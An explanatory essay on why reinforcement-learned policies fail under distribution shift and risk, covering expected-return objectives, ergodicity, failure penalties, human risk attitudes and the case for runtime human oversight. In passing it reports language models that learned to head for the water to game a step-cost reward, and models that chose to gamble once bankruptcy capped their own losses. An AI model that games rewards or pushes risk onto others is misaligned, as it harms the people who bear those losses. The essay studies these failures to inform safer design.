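# Why policies learned by reinforcement fail in new situations, and the case for human oversight

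## Learned policies and the ways they fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a score for each result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score, without being told which decisions are right. Engineers have applied the method to board games, video games and robots, and more recently to language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes reasoning models as fundamentally learning in this way, from rewards that a program can check.

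Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to the action it takes. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network. A policy that does very well in training can still fail in use, and in quite different ways.

### States, actions and rewards

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) set out the standard textbook vocabulary. They divide the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives the state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. For a robot arm that moves objects, the state might be the angles of its joints, the action a set of motor voltages, and the reward +1 for each object it puts in place. In chess the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1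 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A run with a natural end, such as one game or one trip through a maze, is called an episode, and the next episode starts afresh.

A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of this loop. It specifies the possible states, actions and rewards, and the probability of each next state and reward for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. A single photograph of a moving ball would not be enough, because it doesn't show the ball's speed.

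Training searches for the policy, written π, with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and it multiplies a reward once for every step the reward lies in the future. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. The summation sign adds up the discounted rewards of one run, and this total is the return. Discounting also keeps the total finite when a task never ends. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95. The $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over everything chance can affect, including the starting state, the environment's responses and any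 randomness in the policy itself. The formula has no term for how widely the returns spread around that average.

Most algorithms use a value function, which gives the expected return from a given state under a given policy. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. This relation lets an agent improve its estimates after every step, without waiting for the episode to end.

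### Training first, use afterwards

In *Q-learning*, an early trial-and-error algorithm, the agent keeps a table with an estimate of the return that follows each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability (0.1 in the textbook's example) it moves at random to try alternatives. After each move, it shifts that move's estimate towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate available in the new state. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network because realistic tasks have far too many states to list.

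An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes while it learns. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, trained two algorithms to steer a robot across a small island without touching the water. Both learned the task, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times in the process. Developers therefore do most training in a simulator or on a fixed set of tasks, where they can simply reset the environment after a failure. They then put the policy to work with little or no further learning. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, strictly separate training and use. Their agent learns only from its training environments, then has a single episode to solve an environment it has not seen before.

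### Three failures on one grid

The world that Kenton and colleagues used is small enough to draw. It is a grid of five cells by five, with one goal cell and one lava cell. Reaching the goal earns +1 and entering the lava earns −1, and either one ends the episode. If fifty moves pass without either, the episode ends with a reward of 0. One possible layout, with S for the start, L for the lava and G for the goal, looks like this:

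```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
S  .  L  .  G
```

The shortest routes to the goal take six moves, and all of them cross the cell directly above the lava. A route through the middle row takes eight moves and avoids that cell. Kenton and colleagues used no discounting, but suppose the discount factor γ is 0.95.

A suboptimal policy makes the agent wander around the upper rows. The agent either reaches the goal on the thirtieth move, when discounting has reduced the +1 to 0.23, or never reaches it and gets 0. The usual cause is training that was too short or exploration that never found a good route.

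A brittle policy works until the layout changes. Suppose every training episode used the layout above. The policy's input includes the lava's position, but that position never varied, so the policy never learned to base its actions on it. A network can score perfectly by repeating one fixed sequence of moves. If someone then moves the lava up two cells, the eight-move route, previously the careful one, runs into it. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes even freeing one cell as a major distribution shift for an agent trained on a single layout. Leike and colleagues ran a similar test, moving a bridge over a lava lake by one cell between training and use. Their agents became erratic, sometimes running at the lava or bumping into the same wall for the whole episode. Kenton and colleagues also saw agents enter the lava on new layouts after scoring perfectly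 in training.

An unacceptably risky policy takes the short cut beside the lava. On a dry floor this is the best policy, because the six-move route has a return of 0.77 and the eight-move route 0.70. If the floor above the lava is slippery and the agent slides in on one run in fifty, the expected return of the short cut drops only to 0.74. Training that works as intended will still select it, although most people would refuse to risk a robot, let alone a passenger, to save two moves.

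Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example follows the same pattern. Each move loses 1 point, and stepping off the cliff loses 100. Q-learning learned the path along the edge and sometimes fell because it kept making occasional random moves. Sarsa, an algorithm whose estimates take those random moves into account, learned a longer path away from the edge. If the random moves gradually die out, both algorithms end up on the edge path, which is the best route as long as every move goes as planned.

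### Tolerable failures and catastrophes

Kenton and colleagues count running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as an unacceptable catastrophe. A timeout only loses some time, because the grid is unchanged and someone can restart the robot, carry it to the goal or give the job to another machine. Once the robot enters the lava, nobody can get it back out. This difference is easy to miss in a simulator, which resets after both.

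Whether an action is catastrophic is also a matter of judgement. Evans, in *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, defines catastrophic actions as those a human overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances. In his example, driving too slowly is merely suboptimal, while leaving the road and hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic. Which actions count as catastrophic has to depend on the task. Standing still is harmless on the grid, but a car that stands still in the fast lane of a motorway to avoid an accident may cause one.

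The reward may not reflect the difference between a catastrophe and a tolerable failure. In the five-by-five grid, entering the lava scores exactly as far below a timeout as reaching the goal scores above it, though the robot's owner would hardly weigh the two equally. A reward can even rank the catastrophe above the tolerable failure. Çağatan and Zhao trained small language models on a text version of the island task, where every move subtracts 1 point and entering the water ends the episode. Their training method generates several attempts and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. Attempts that ended early in the water lost fewer points than attempts that wandered without finding the goal, so the models learned to head for the water.

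One response is to separate the objective from the safety cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes problems in which the agent maximises $J(\pi)$ but must keep a separate cost, such as the number of entries into unsafe states, below a set limit. The common version limits the expected total cost, so it still permits an occasional accident. A stricter version allows no violation at any step, which is much harder to achieve by learning alone.

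### Chance and ignorance

The slippery floor and the relocated lava also involve different kinds of uncertainty. The floor poses aleatoric risk, which comes from chance in the world and remains even when the odds are known. The lava involves epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing how the world works. The terms come from the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge (*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, 2025). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds that the coin will land heads and that the word means "head" rather than "tail", but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word.

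On the grid, an agent that does not know where the lava is faces epistemic uncertainty, and enough experience of that layout removes the danger. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts fixed obstacles and hazards in this category, and separates them from actions that can still backfire once the agent fully understands its world. The slide into the lava is a risk of the second kind, because an agent that knows the 2% figure exactly will still fall in on one run in fifty if it keeps taking the short cut.

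The same source of uncertainty can count as chance in one model and as ignorance in another. A coin toss becomes predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state, and a robot that seems to slip at random might find, once it has a moisture sensor, that it slips only on wet patches. More data does not always cure ignorance, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not due to chance and yet cannot be removed by any amount of data from the usual source, though a single observation of a different kind removes it. A plausible everyday example is a simulator whose floors are always dry. A robot could train there for a billion episodes without learning anything about wet floors, but it could learn a great deal from one measurement on a real wet floor.

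### Changed situations, and someone watching

Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. Situations unlike the training data are out-of-distribution. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers use these terms inconsistently, and trace every shift to a change in at least one of five parts of the interaction:

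- the starting situation, for example a new position for the robot or the lava
- the way the agent observes the world, such as a camera under different lighting
- the way its chosen actions are carried out, such as a motor that sometimes turns the wrong way
- the way the world responds to actions, such as a floor that has become slippery
- the reward

Good performance under one such change is no evidence of good performance under another. An agent that copes with any arrangement of lava may still fail on a wet floor. A shift can also turn one failure into another. The short cut is the best route while the floor is dry, but the same policy becomes risky when the floor gets wet.

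Runtime oversight means watching a system while it acts, with the power to block an action, correct it or take over. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes it from design reviews, audits and monitoring of products already on the market, which also matter but do not involve a person during the action. The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight as a main way of reducing risk. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), this includes the ability to notice anomalies, to avoid relying too much on the machine, and to intervene or override it.

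On the grid, an overseer has to act before the robot slides, because someone who reads the log afterwards can't prevent the loss. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that effective oversight is hard when software agents work faster than people can follow, that some actions may be impossible to undo, and that constant supervision reduces the value of a system whose selling point is that it works alone. Given these drawbacks, oversight is worthwhile only where training leaves a danger behind, so we need to know which of these failures better training could remove.

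## Why maximising expected discounted reward can favour a ruinous action

Even a better-trained agent takes the slippery short cut beside the lava, because that route has the highest expected return. It loses the robot on one run in fifty. With other numbers, the policy that maximises $J(\pi)$ ends in ruin almost every time, even if the agent knows every probability exactly.

### A delivery robot with known odds

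*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step, down to a minimum of 0. A direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd.

A successful direct trip earns 90 points, so the average direct trip earns 0.99 × 90, or 89.1. The safe route earns 80, so the direct route is better by 9.1 points on a single trip. But a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, about 37%, of surviving 100 trips, and if it continues long enough, someone will almost surely destroy it. Its expected total over those 100 trips is about 5,650 points, compared with 8,000 on the safe route.

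The error here comes from looking only one trip ahead. An agent that maximised its undiscounted total reward over 100 trips would take the safe route on most of them, but discounting brings the error back because it gives later trips less weight.

### How discounting shrinks the lost future

Suppose each trip counts *d* times as much as the one before it, and ignore for the moment that safe trips take longer. The safe route is then worth 80 + 80*d* + 80*d*² and so on, which adds up to 80/(1 − *d*). On the direct route the robot also has to survive to make the next trip, so each later trip shrinks by 0.99*d* instead of *d*:

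$$V_{\text{direct}} = \frac{89.1}{1 - 0.99d} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{safe}} = \frac{80}{1 - d}$$

The direct route has the higher value when *d* is below about 0.92. At *d* = 0.9, the direct route is worth 817 points and the safe route 800. At *d* = 0.95, the direct route is worth 1,497 points and the safe route 1,600.

Taking the direct route once gains 9.1 points but carries a 1% chance of losing every later trip. With *d* = 0.9, all later trips together are worth 720 points today, the same as nine safe trips. The expected loss is 1% of that, or 7.2 points, so the gamble raises expected discounted reward. With *d* = 0.95, the later trips are worth 1,520 points and the expected loss is 15.2, so the gamble lowers it. The crowd is equally dangerous in both cases, and the owner loses the same robot if the gamble fails.

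Discounting by 0.9 is also mathematically the same as not discounting but assuming a 10% chance that the work ends after each trip. When the chance of stopping is already that high, one more percentage point of risk matters little.

Most algorithms discount per time step rather than per trip, so they discount longer trips more. Even a factor of 0.99 per step comes to about 0.90 over a ten-step trip and 0.82 over a twenty-step one. Once we count the trip lengths, the safe route has the higher expected discounted reward only if the factor per step is above roughly 0.9992.

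Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, object to the standard objective in general because, they say, it ignores catastrophes of low probability. That is slightly overstated, since the 1% does enter the sum, but small, frequent gains can outweigh it. They propose a constrained problem that limits the probability of ever reaching a failure state. With a limit of 5%, the robot could take the direct route five times in its life, at a total risk of 4.9%, and would then have to keep to the safe one whatever the discount factor.

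The direct route is better for an owner who can have a new robot take over the next trip if replacing the lost one costs less than 910 points. For that owner, losing a robot occasionally is an ordinary business expense. The argument against the direct route applies to losses that nobody can undo or compensate for.

### A bet whose average misleads

Looking further ahead solves the robot's problem, but not every problem of this kind. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which a player starts with 100 points and bets on a fair coin. Heads increases the stake by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%. A player who always stakes everything gains 5% per round on average, so the mean after *T* rounds is 100 × 1.05ᵀ, which grows without limit.

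After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but three of the four results are losses. One head and one tail multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a run with as many heads as tails loses 10% every two rounds. To be ahead after 1,000 rounds, the player needs at least 558 heads, which happens in roughly one run in 7,000. The mean keeps growing because those few runs win enormous sums, even though almost all runs shrink towards zero.

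The property that this game lacks is called ergodicity. A reward process is ergodic if the average reward at one step, taken over very many runs, equals the average reward per step along one endless run:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_t^{(j)} \;=\; \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k^{(i)}$$

Here $r_t^{(j)}$ is the reward at step $t$ of run $j$. The equality has to hold for every step $t$ and, with probability 1, for every run $i$. It also fails for the direct delivery route. The first trip earns 89 points on average across many robots, but any one robot earns a finite sum and then nothing for ever, so its average over an endless run is 0.

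When rewards are ergodic, maximising the expected reward at each step also maximises the long-run growth of a single agent's return. When they are not, maximising one may not maximise the other, and a policy that does well on average can be bad for an individual. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a driving policy that gets half its passengers to their destination very fast and crashes with the other half. The average reward may be excellent, but each passenger makes only one journey and has a 50% chance of crashing.

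One experiment tested whether a learning algorithm would arrive at such a ruinous policy by letting an agent choose what fraction of its wealth to stake each round. The agent trained for 100,000 episodes with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The finished policy then ran 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting each run with 100 points. The median run ended with 0.00025 points. The policy was still good by the standard of expected return, because a few very successful runs raised the mean to 115. Over a million runs, the mean was about 48,010.

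The team then rewarded the agent with the change in the logarithm of its wealth. When the agent stakes everything, heads gives a reward of +0.41 and tails −0.51, so the expected reward is negative. The best stake is 25%, as given by the Kelly criterion from betting theory, and with it wealth grows by about 0.6% per round in the long run. Agents trained on this reward ended with a median wealth of 5,645 and a mean of 15,883, although training sometimes got stuck on a policy of staking nothing.

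The logarithm works here because wealth in this game multiplies from round to round. Baumann and colleagues also propose a way to learn a suitable transformation from data when the dynamics are unknown, but researchers have so far applied such methods only to fairly simple tasks. Other approaches keep the reward unchanged and replace the mean with a different summary of the returns, such as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst outcomes.

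Average-reward reinforcement learning drops the discount factor and maximises the long-run reward per step. It would choose the safe delivery route, which earns 80 points per trip for ever, while the direct one eventually earns nothing. But Baumann and colleagues point out that it would still bet everything on the coin, because it takes the expected value before the long-run average, and this removes the fluctuations that ruin a single player. They leave open how discounting fits into their account.

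### Losses that end with the episode

A further problem arises when the agent can't lose more than it has. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents whose budget rises and falls with their rewards, in a process that stops when the budget reaches zero. An agent with a budget of 10 that causes a loss of 100 therefore records a loss of only 10, and someone else bears the remaining 90. They call this limited liability, after the rule that shareholders of a bankrupt company don't have to pay its debts.

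In their example, an AI assistant tries to satisfy a user who has limited patience. A satisfied user is worth +10, a neutral one +1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The user breaks off the conversation when the running total falls to zero. The assistant has a budget of 10 and one answer left to give:

| Answer | Possible results | Expected reward, all losses counted | Expected reward, losses capped at 10 |
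|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme, deeply detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

When all losses are counted, the moderate answer is best. The cap reduces both bad results to −10, and the extreme answer then scores best because its bad result is less likely. A heavier penalty makes no difference. If the penalty for a very dissatisfied user were 1,000 points instead of 100, the assistant would still record a loss of 10 and choose the same answer. According to Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the designer instead has to raise the reward for a result that the dangerous action cannot produce, in this case the neutral one. This may not be possible if every available action can lead to the bad result.

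The cap doesn't always encourage risk. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a small budget and little time left tends to gamble, whereas one with a small budget and a long future tends to choose actions that keep it operating. With a large enough budget, the agent maximises the expected reward. The delivery robot also takes more risk as its horizon shortens. If it plans for exactly 100 trips without discounting, its best policy is to take the safe route for the first 89 and the direct route for the last 11. By then the remaining trips are worth too little to protect, and the plan gives no value to trips after the 100th, even if the owner wants them.

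A small version of the problem was also tried on language models current in early 2025. Each model had one dollar and could either take a certain dollar or flip a coin for plus or minus ten, and the game stopped when the money ran out. Over three rounds, if nobody collects the debt, flipping first gives an expected final sum of $6.88, against $6.50 for taking the dollar first. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all chose the flip when the prompt let them think for as long as they needed, and o3's answer included the point that bankruptcy caps the loss. When the prompt asked for a quick answer, all three took the dollar. So did two models without extended reasoning, and over ten rounds every model took it. The test is meant as an illustration rather than a statistical result, but it suggests that better reasoning can make a model more willing to gamble when somebody else bears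 the losses.

### When a large penalty repairs the objective

The standard reply is that the designer chose the wrong numbers, and that the best policy will avoid ruin if the penalty for it is large enough and the discount factor is close to 1.

The reply is correct for the delivery robot. With *d* = 0.9, a penalty of just over 190 points for losing the robot makes the safe route best. Even an agent that gave the future no weight would take the safe route if the penalty were above 910 points.

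*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough finite penalty for failure makes the best policies avoid failure wherever it is avoidable. The proof assumes that every action has one fixed outcome and that there is a limit on how long an unavoidable failure can take to arrive. Any larger penalty also works, and the policy remains the best of the safe ones.

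That delay matters because the fatal mistake usually comes before the failure itself. A car that is going too fast to stop has not yet hit the pedestrian, but no action can now prevent it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a formula for a sufficient penalty. If ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, an unavoidable failure arrives within $H$ steps, and the agent receives −*C* at every step after it, then safe actions always have the higher value if

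$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

Because the denominator contains a power of γ, an agent that discounts heavily may need a huge penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and failure comes within 10 steps, *C* has to exceed 0.11 when γ = 0.99 and 1.87 when γ = 0.9. If failure takes up to 50 steps, these thresholds rise to 0.65 and 193. Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm around the formula and tested it on simulated robots that had to run without falling over or hitting their heads. The algorithm caused far fewer accidents than several other safe-learning methods at a similar level of performance, though it didn't eliminate accidents.

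A discount factor near 1 therefore usually reduces the penalty that the designer needs, but it can increase it when the agent loses points merely by staying safe, because a far-sighted agent counts more of those future losses. Suppose the agent loses 1 point at every step and has found no way to the goal. With γ = 0.99, wandering for ever loses a discounted total of 100 points, so stepping into the lava for a penalty of 50 scores better. With γ = 0.9, wandering loses only 10. *ROSARL* (2023), which looks for the smallest sufficient penalty, gives an example in which the agent enters the unsafe state for this reason, and the language models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on the island task learned to head for the water in a similar way.

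The coin game is another exception because a player's wealth shrinks without ever reaching zero, which leaves no single moment of ruin to penalise. A designer could penalise falling below some chosen level, but over enough rounds the growing mean wealth would outweigh any fixed penalty.

Penalties also work badly when people will accept a limited risk. With *d* = 0.9, the delivery robot always takes the direct route if the penalty is below 190 points and never takes it if the penalty is higher. A 5% lifetime limit would call for five direct trips and then no more, but no size of penalty produces that behaviour. At exactly 190 points the two routes tie, so a learning algorithm might settle on either route or any mixture of the two. Massiani and colleagues describe the same tie in a two-action example and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk.

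*Vulcan* (2018) makes a related point using a single choice among several actions, and credits it to earlier work by Undurti and How. In the delivery example, a third route might earn 83 points on average with a 0.5% risk of losing the robot. If the robot has to commit to one route and the risk limit is 0.5% per trip, this is the best route allowed. But for a single trip, it beats the safe route only if the penalty for losing the robot is below 600 points, and beats the direct route only if the penalty is above 1,220, so no penalty makes it the best choice.

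### Penalties that are too small or too large

In practice, designers often set the penalty far too low. Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined published reward functions for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). For nine of them, they could compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed the higher return.

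For the other two, they calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Even under the stricter one, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still match the expected return of staying parked. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, and the calculations leave out discounting, but the gap is far too wide for these details to explain.

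A reward function can easily favour a ruinous action if its penalty for ruin is too small. Suppose a completed trip earns 100 points and a parked car earns 0. For parking to score better whenever the risk of a crash exceeds one in 10,000 trips, the penalty for a crash must be about a million points. Few people would guess that number, and a policy trained with the right penalty still learns nothing from it about kinds of crash that never occurred in training.

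Large penalties can stop an agent from learning the task at all. Early in training, almost every attempt at a difficult task fails. If each failure is heavily penalised, the agent may learn to keep still before it learns to do the task. *Trajectory First* (2025) reports a test in which the researchers sharply raised the collision penalty for a robot that had to press a button. A standard method then produced policies that never touched the button, with returns near zero. The researchers' own method, which begins by searching for successful movements, still solved the task, so the task was still possible, but the higher penalty had made the solution harder to find.

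The effect can also be milder than complete paralysis. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) reports that, in a task where a car has to recover from a skid and avoid an obstacle, raising the weight on safety from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the success rate. It suggests that the policy had become too cautious for a manoeuvre that requires decisive action.

Sometimes, however, doing nothing is the best policy under the reward. If even a perfect driver crashes once in 10,000 trips, any crash penalty well above a million points makes staying parked the best policy, and more training won't get the car to move. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to do harm in such cases, where chance makes complete safety impossible, and recommend setting a limit on the risk instead.

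When the only difficulty is learning, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it as the driving improves. The final penalty should reflect the risk people are willing to accept. Training cannot determine that value, so Knox and colleagues look for it in human behaviour, such as how often people crash and their decisions to stay at home in severe weather.

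## Human attitudes to risk, and training that tries to match them

Human behaviour is a sensible place to look for an acceptable level of risk, but it fits the objective $J(\pi)$ badly. That objective ranks policies by their average return, and most people do not rank gambles by their average result. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, compare three bets:

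- a fair coin that wins 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails
- a fair coin that wins 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails
- a lottery with a million balls, one of which wins about 5.5 million, while all the others lose 1

Each bet gains 4.5 on average, so training a policy to maximise expected return does not favour any of them. Nearly all people would prefer some of these bets to others, because the million-point coin flip ruins half the people who take it and the lottery almost always loses. A person is risk-averse if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

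### How people choose between gambles

Clatterbuck and colleagues review decades of experiments. In one, Holt and Laury offered ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who always chooses the higher average payout picks the safer lottery four times and then switches. Depending on the condition, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse and tended to switch later, while 6% to 15% were risk-seeking. Participants were more cautious when the money was real. Binswanger offered lotteries to farmers in India, with prizes that sometimes exceeded a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were somewhat risk-averse, and they became more so as the stakes rose.

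Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, can explain much of this. It replaces each sum of money with its utility, a number for how much the person values it, and averages the utilities. If a second million is worth less to someone than the first, that person will turn down many gambles that would make money on average.

The theory cannot explain a pair of choices that Allais described in 1953:

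| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. Yet both choices offer the same trade, an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, taking the sure million means that 0.11 × *u*($1 million) is larger than 0.10 × *u*($5 million). Taking the 10% chance of $5 million in the second choice means that it is smaller, so no set of utilities for money fits both choices.

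### Losses and rare events

Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people choose, whether or not their choices are rational. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the later, cumulative version, which differs from expected utility theory in three ways.

People judge results against a reference point, often their present situation, and see anything above it as a gain and anything below it as a loss. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, which is known as loss aversion. With the commonly used parameters, a gain or loss of size *y* has the value

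$$v(\text{gain}) = y^{0.88} \qquad\qquad v(\text{loss}) = -2.25\,y^{0.88}$$

Finally, people act as if rare events were more likely than they are. One common formula turns a probability *p* into the weight

$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\eta}}$$

where η lies between 0 and 1. With η = 0.69, a 1% chance gets a weight of almost 6%, while a 50% chance gets 46%. When there are several possible gains or losses, the theory ranks them and applies the formula to the chance of a result at least that extreme. This is the "cumulative" part.

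Changing the reference point can reverse people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the results were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but when the same results were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses.

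A designer has reason to hesitate before copying human choices exactly. People's choices can change with the wording of a question, and few people would want a medical assistant whose advice did the same. The extra weight people give to a rare disaster may be a considered preference or a misjudgement of the odds, and a designer cannot tell which from their choices alone.

### Learning a reward from people who dislike risk

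Human attitudes to risk matter even when nobody intends to copy them, because designers often learn the reward from people's choices. A person compares pairs of behaviours, and an algorithm searches for a reward that would explain the answers. Most such algorithms assume that the person weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. If the person gives a 1% risk of collision six times its proper weight, the algorithm will overestimate their aversion to collisions sixfold. The learned reward predicts the person's choices well when the risk is 1%, but it overstates their aversion when the risk is 50%.

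In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each scene and action, the team ran 50 simulations and recorded five features: the distance kept from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to step aside, progress towards the goal, smoothness and collisions.

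Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. Some averaged utilities, and others followed prospect theory, either with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters or with a stronger profile that counted losses three times as much as gains and distorted probabilities more. One learning algorithm assumed that users average utilities, while the other estimated the reward and the user's attitude to risk together.

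The delivery robot example shows how much the two risk-sensitive profiles differ. With the safe route's 80 points as the reference point, the direct route has a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 80, for an average gain of 9.1. Under Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, the direct route is worth only about +1, so the user would barely accept it. Under the stronger profile it is worth about −6, and the user would refuse.

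Tung and colleagues measured regret in new scenes, meaning how much worse the learned choice was than the user's own choice by the user's standard. With risk-sensitive users, the algorithm that modelled their attitude to risk had substantially lower regret. Its regret kept falling with more comparisons, while the simpler algorithm's stayed higher. With users who averaged utilities, the simpler algorithm did better because the other had to estimate extra parameters that brought no benefit.

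The users in the experiment were simulated, and the risk-sensitive ones followed the same kind of formula that the winning algorithm was fitting. The experiment therefore shows the damage a wrong assumption can do, but real users may not follow this formula any better than they follow expected utility.

### Whose attitude the agent should follow

Even if we could measure a user's attitude to risk perfectly, we would still have to decide whether an agent should adopt it. Clatterbuck and colleagues support deferring to the user with the example of a financial adviser who secretly stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet and wins. The client ends up slightly richer, but still has grounds for complaint if they object to taking such risks whatever the outcome. Deference also suits an assistant that writes emails or arranges meetings in the user's name, because other people will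 attribute its decisions to the user.

But some users have attitudes to risk that no developer should build in. A driver who hates being late may want a car that goes 30 miles an hour over the limit, but other road users would share the danger without having agreed to it.

When nobody knows the user's attitude to risk, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends choosing as if the user had the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, a driver discovers that the seat belts in the back of the car do not work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but can have the belts repaired and arrive late without asking, even if everyone would rather have taken the risk.

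Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A client whose planner is too cautious may retire with much less money. Treating that as less serious than an equal loss is already risk-averse, so the rule assumes part of what it is meant to justify. The objection is convincing for investments, where a missed gain and a loss are both sums of money. It is weaker for a broken seat belt, because arriving earlier cannot make up for a death.

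Deference is also difficult in practice because attitudes to risk are hard to measure. People answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones, and different tests can give different answers about which of two people is more cautious. The same person may leave little time to catch a flight but be very careful with a pension. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore favour offering a few agents, each with a fixed level of risk, from which users choose after rating their own willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. They base this on how people choose retirement portfolios. One investment firm's table for 1970 to 2014 shows customers what each level of risk involves by listing maximum losses of 14%, 32% and 44% for its conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios.

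An agent may have an attitude to risk even if nobody decides what it should be. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested language models on flying a drone in uncertain wind, judging the urgency of medical cases and allocating investments. Some models' attitudes were stable enough to measure across these tasks. Other work, such as *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), aims to instill caution deliberately.

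In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom a machine acts for, and connects it to how a designer should frame the machine's choices. A machine that stands in for its user faces one choice at a time, as the user would. If it stands in for its developer or for society, it is one of thousands of machines making similar choices, and what matters is their combined effect.

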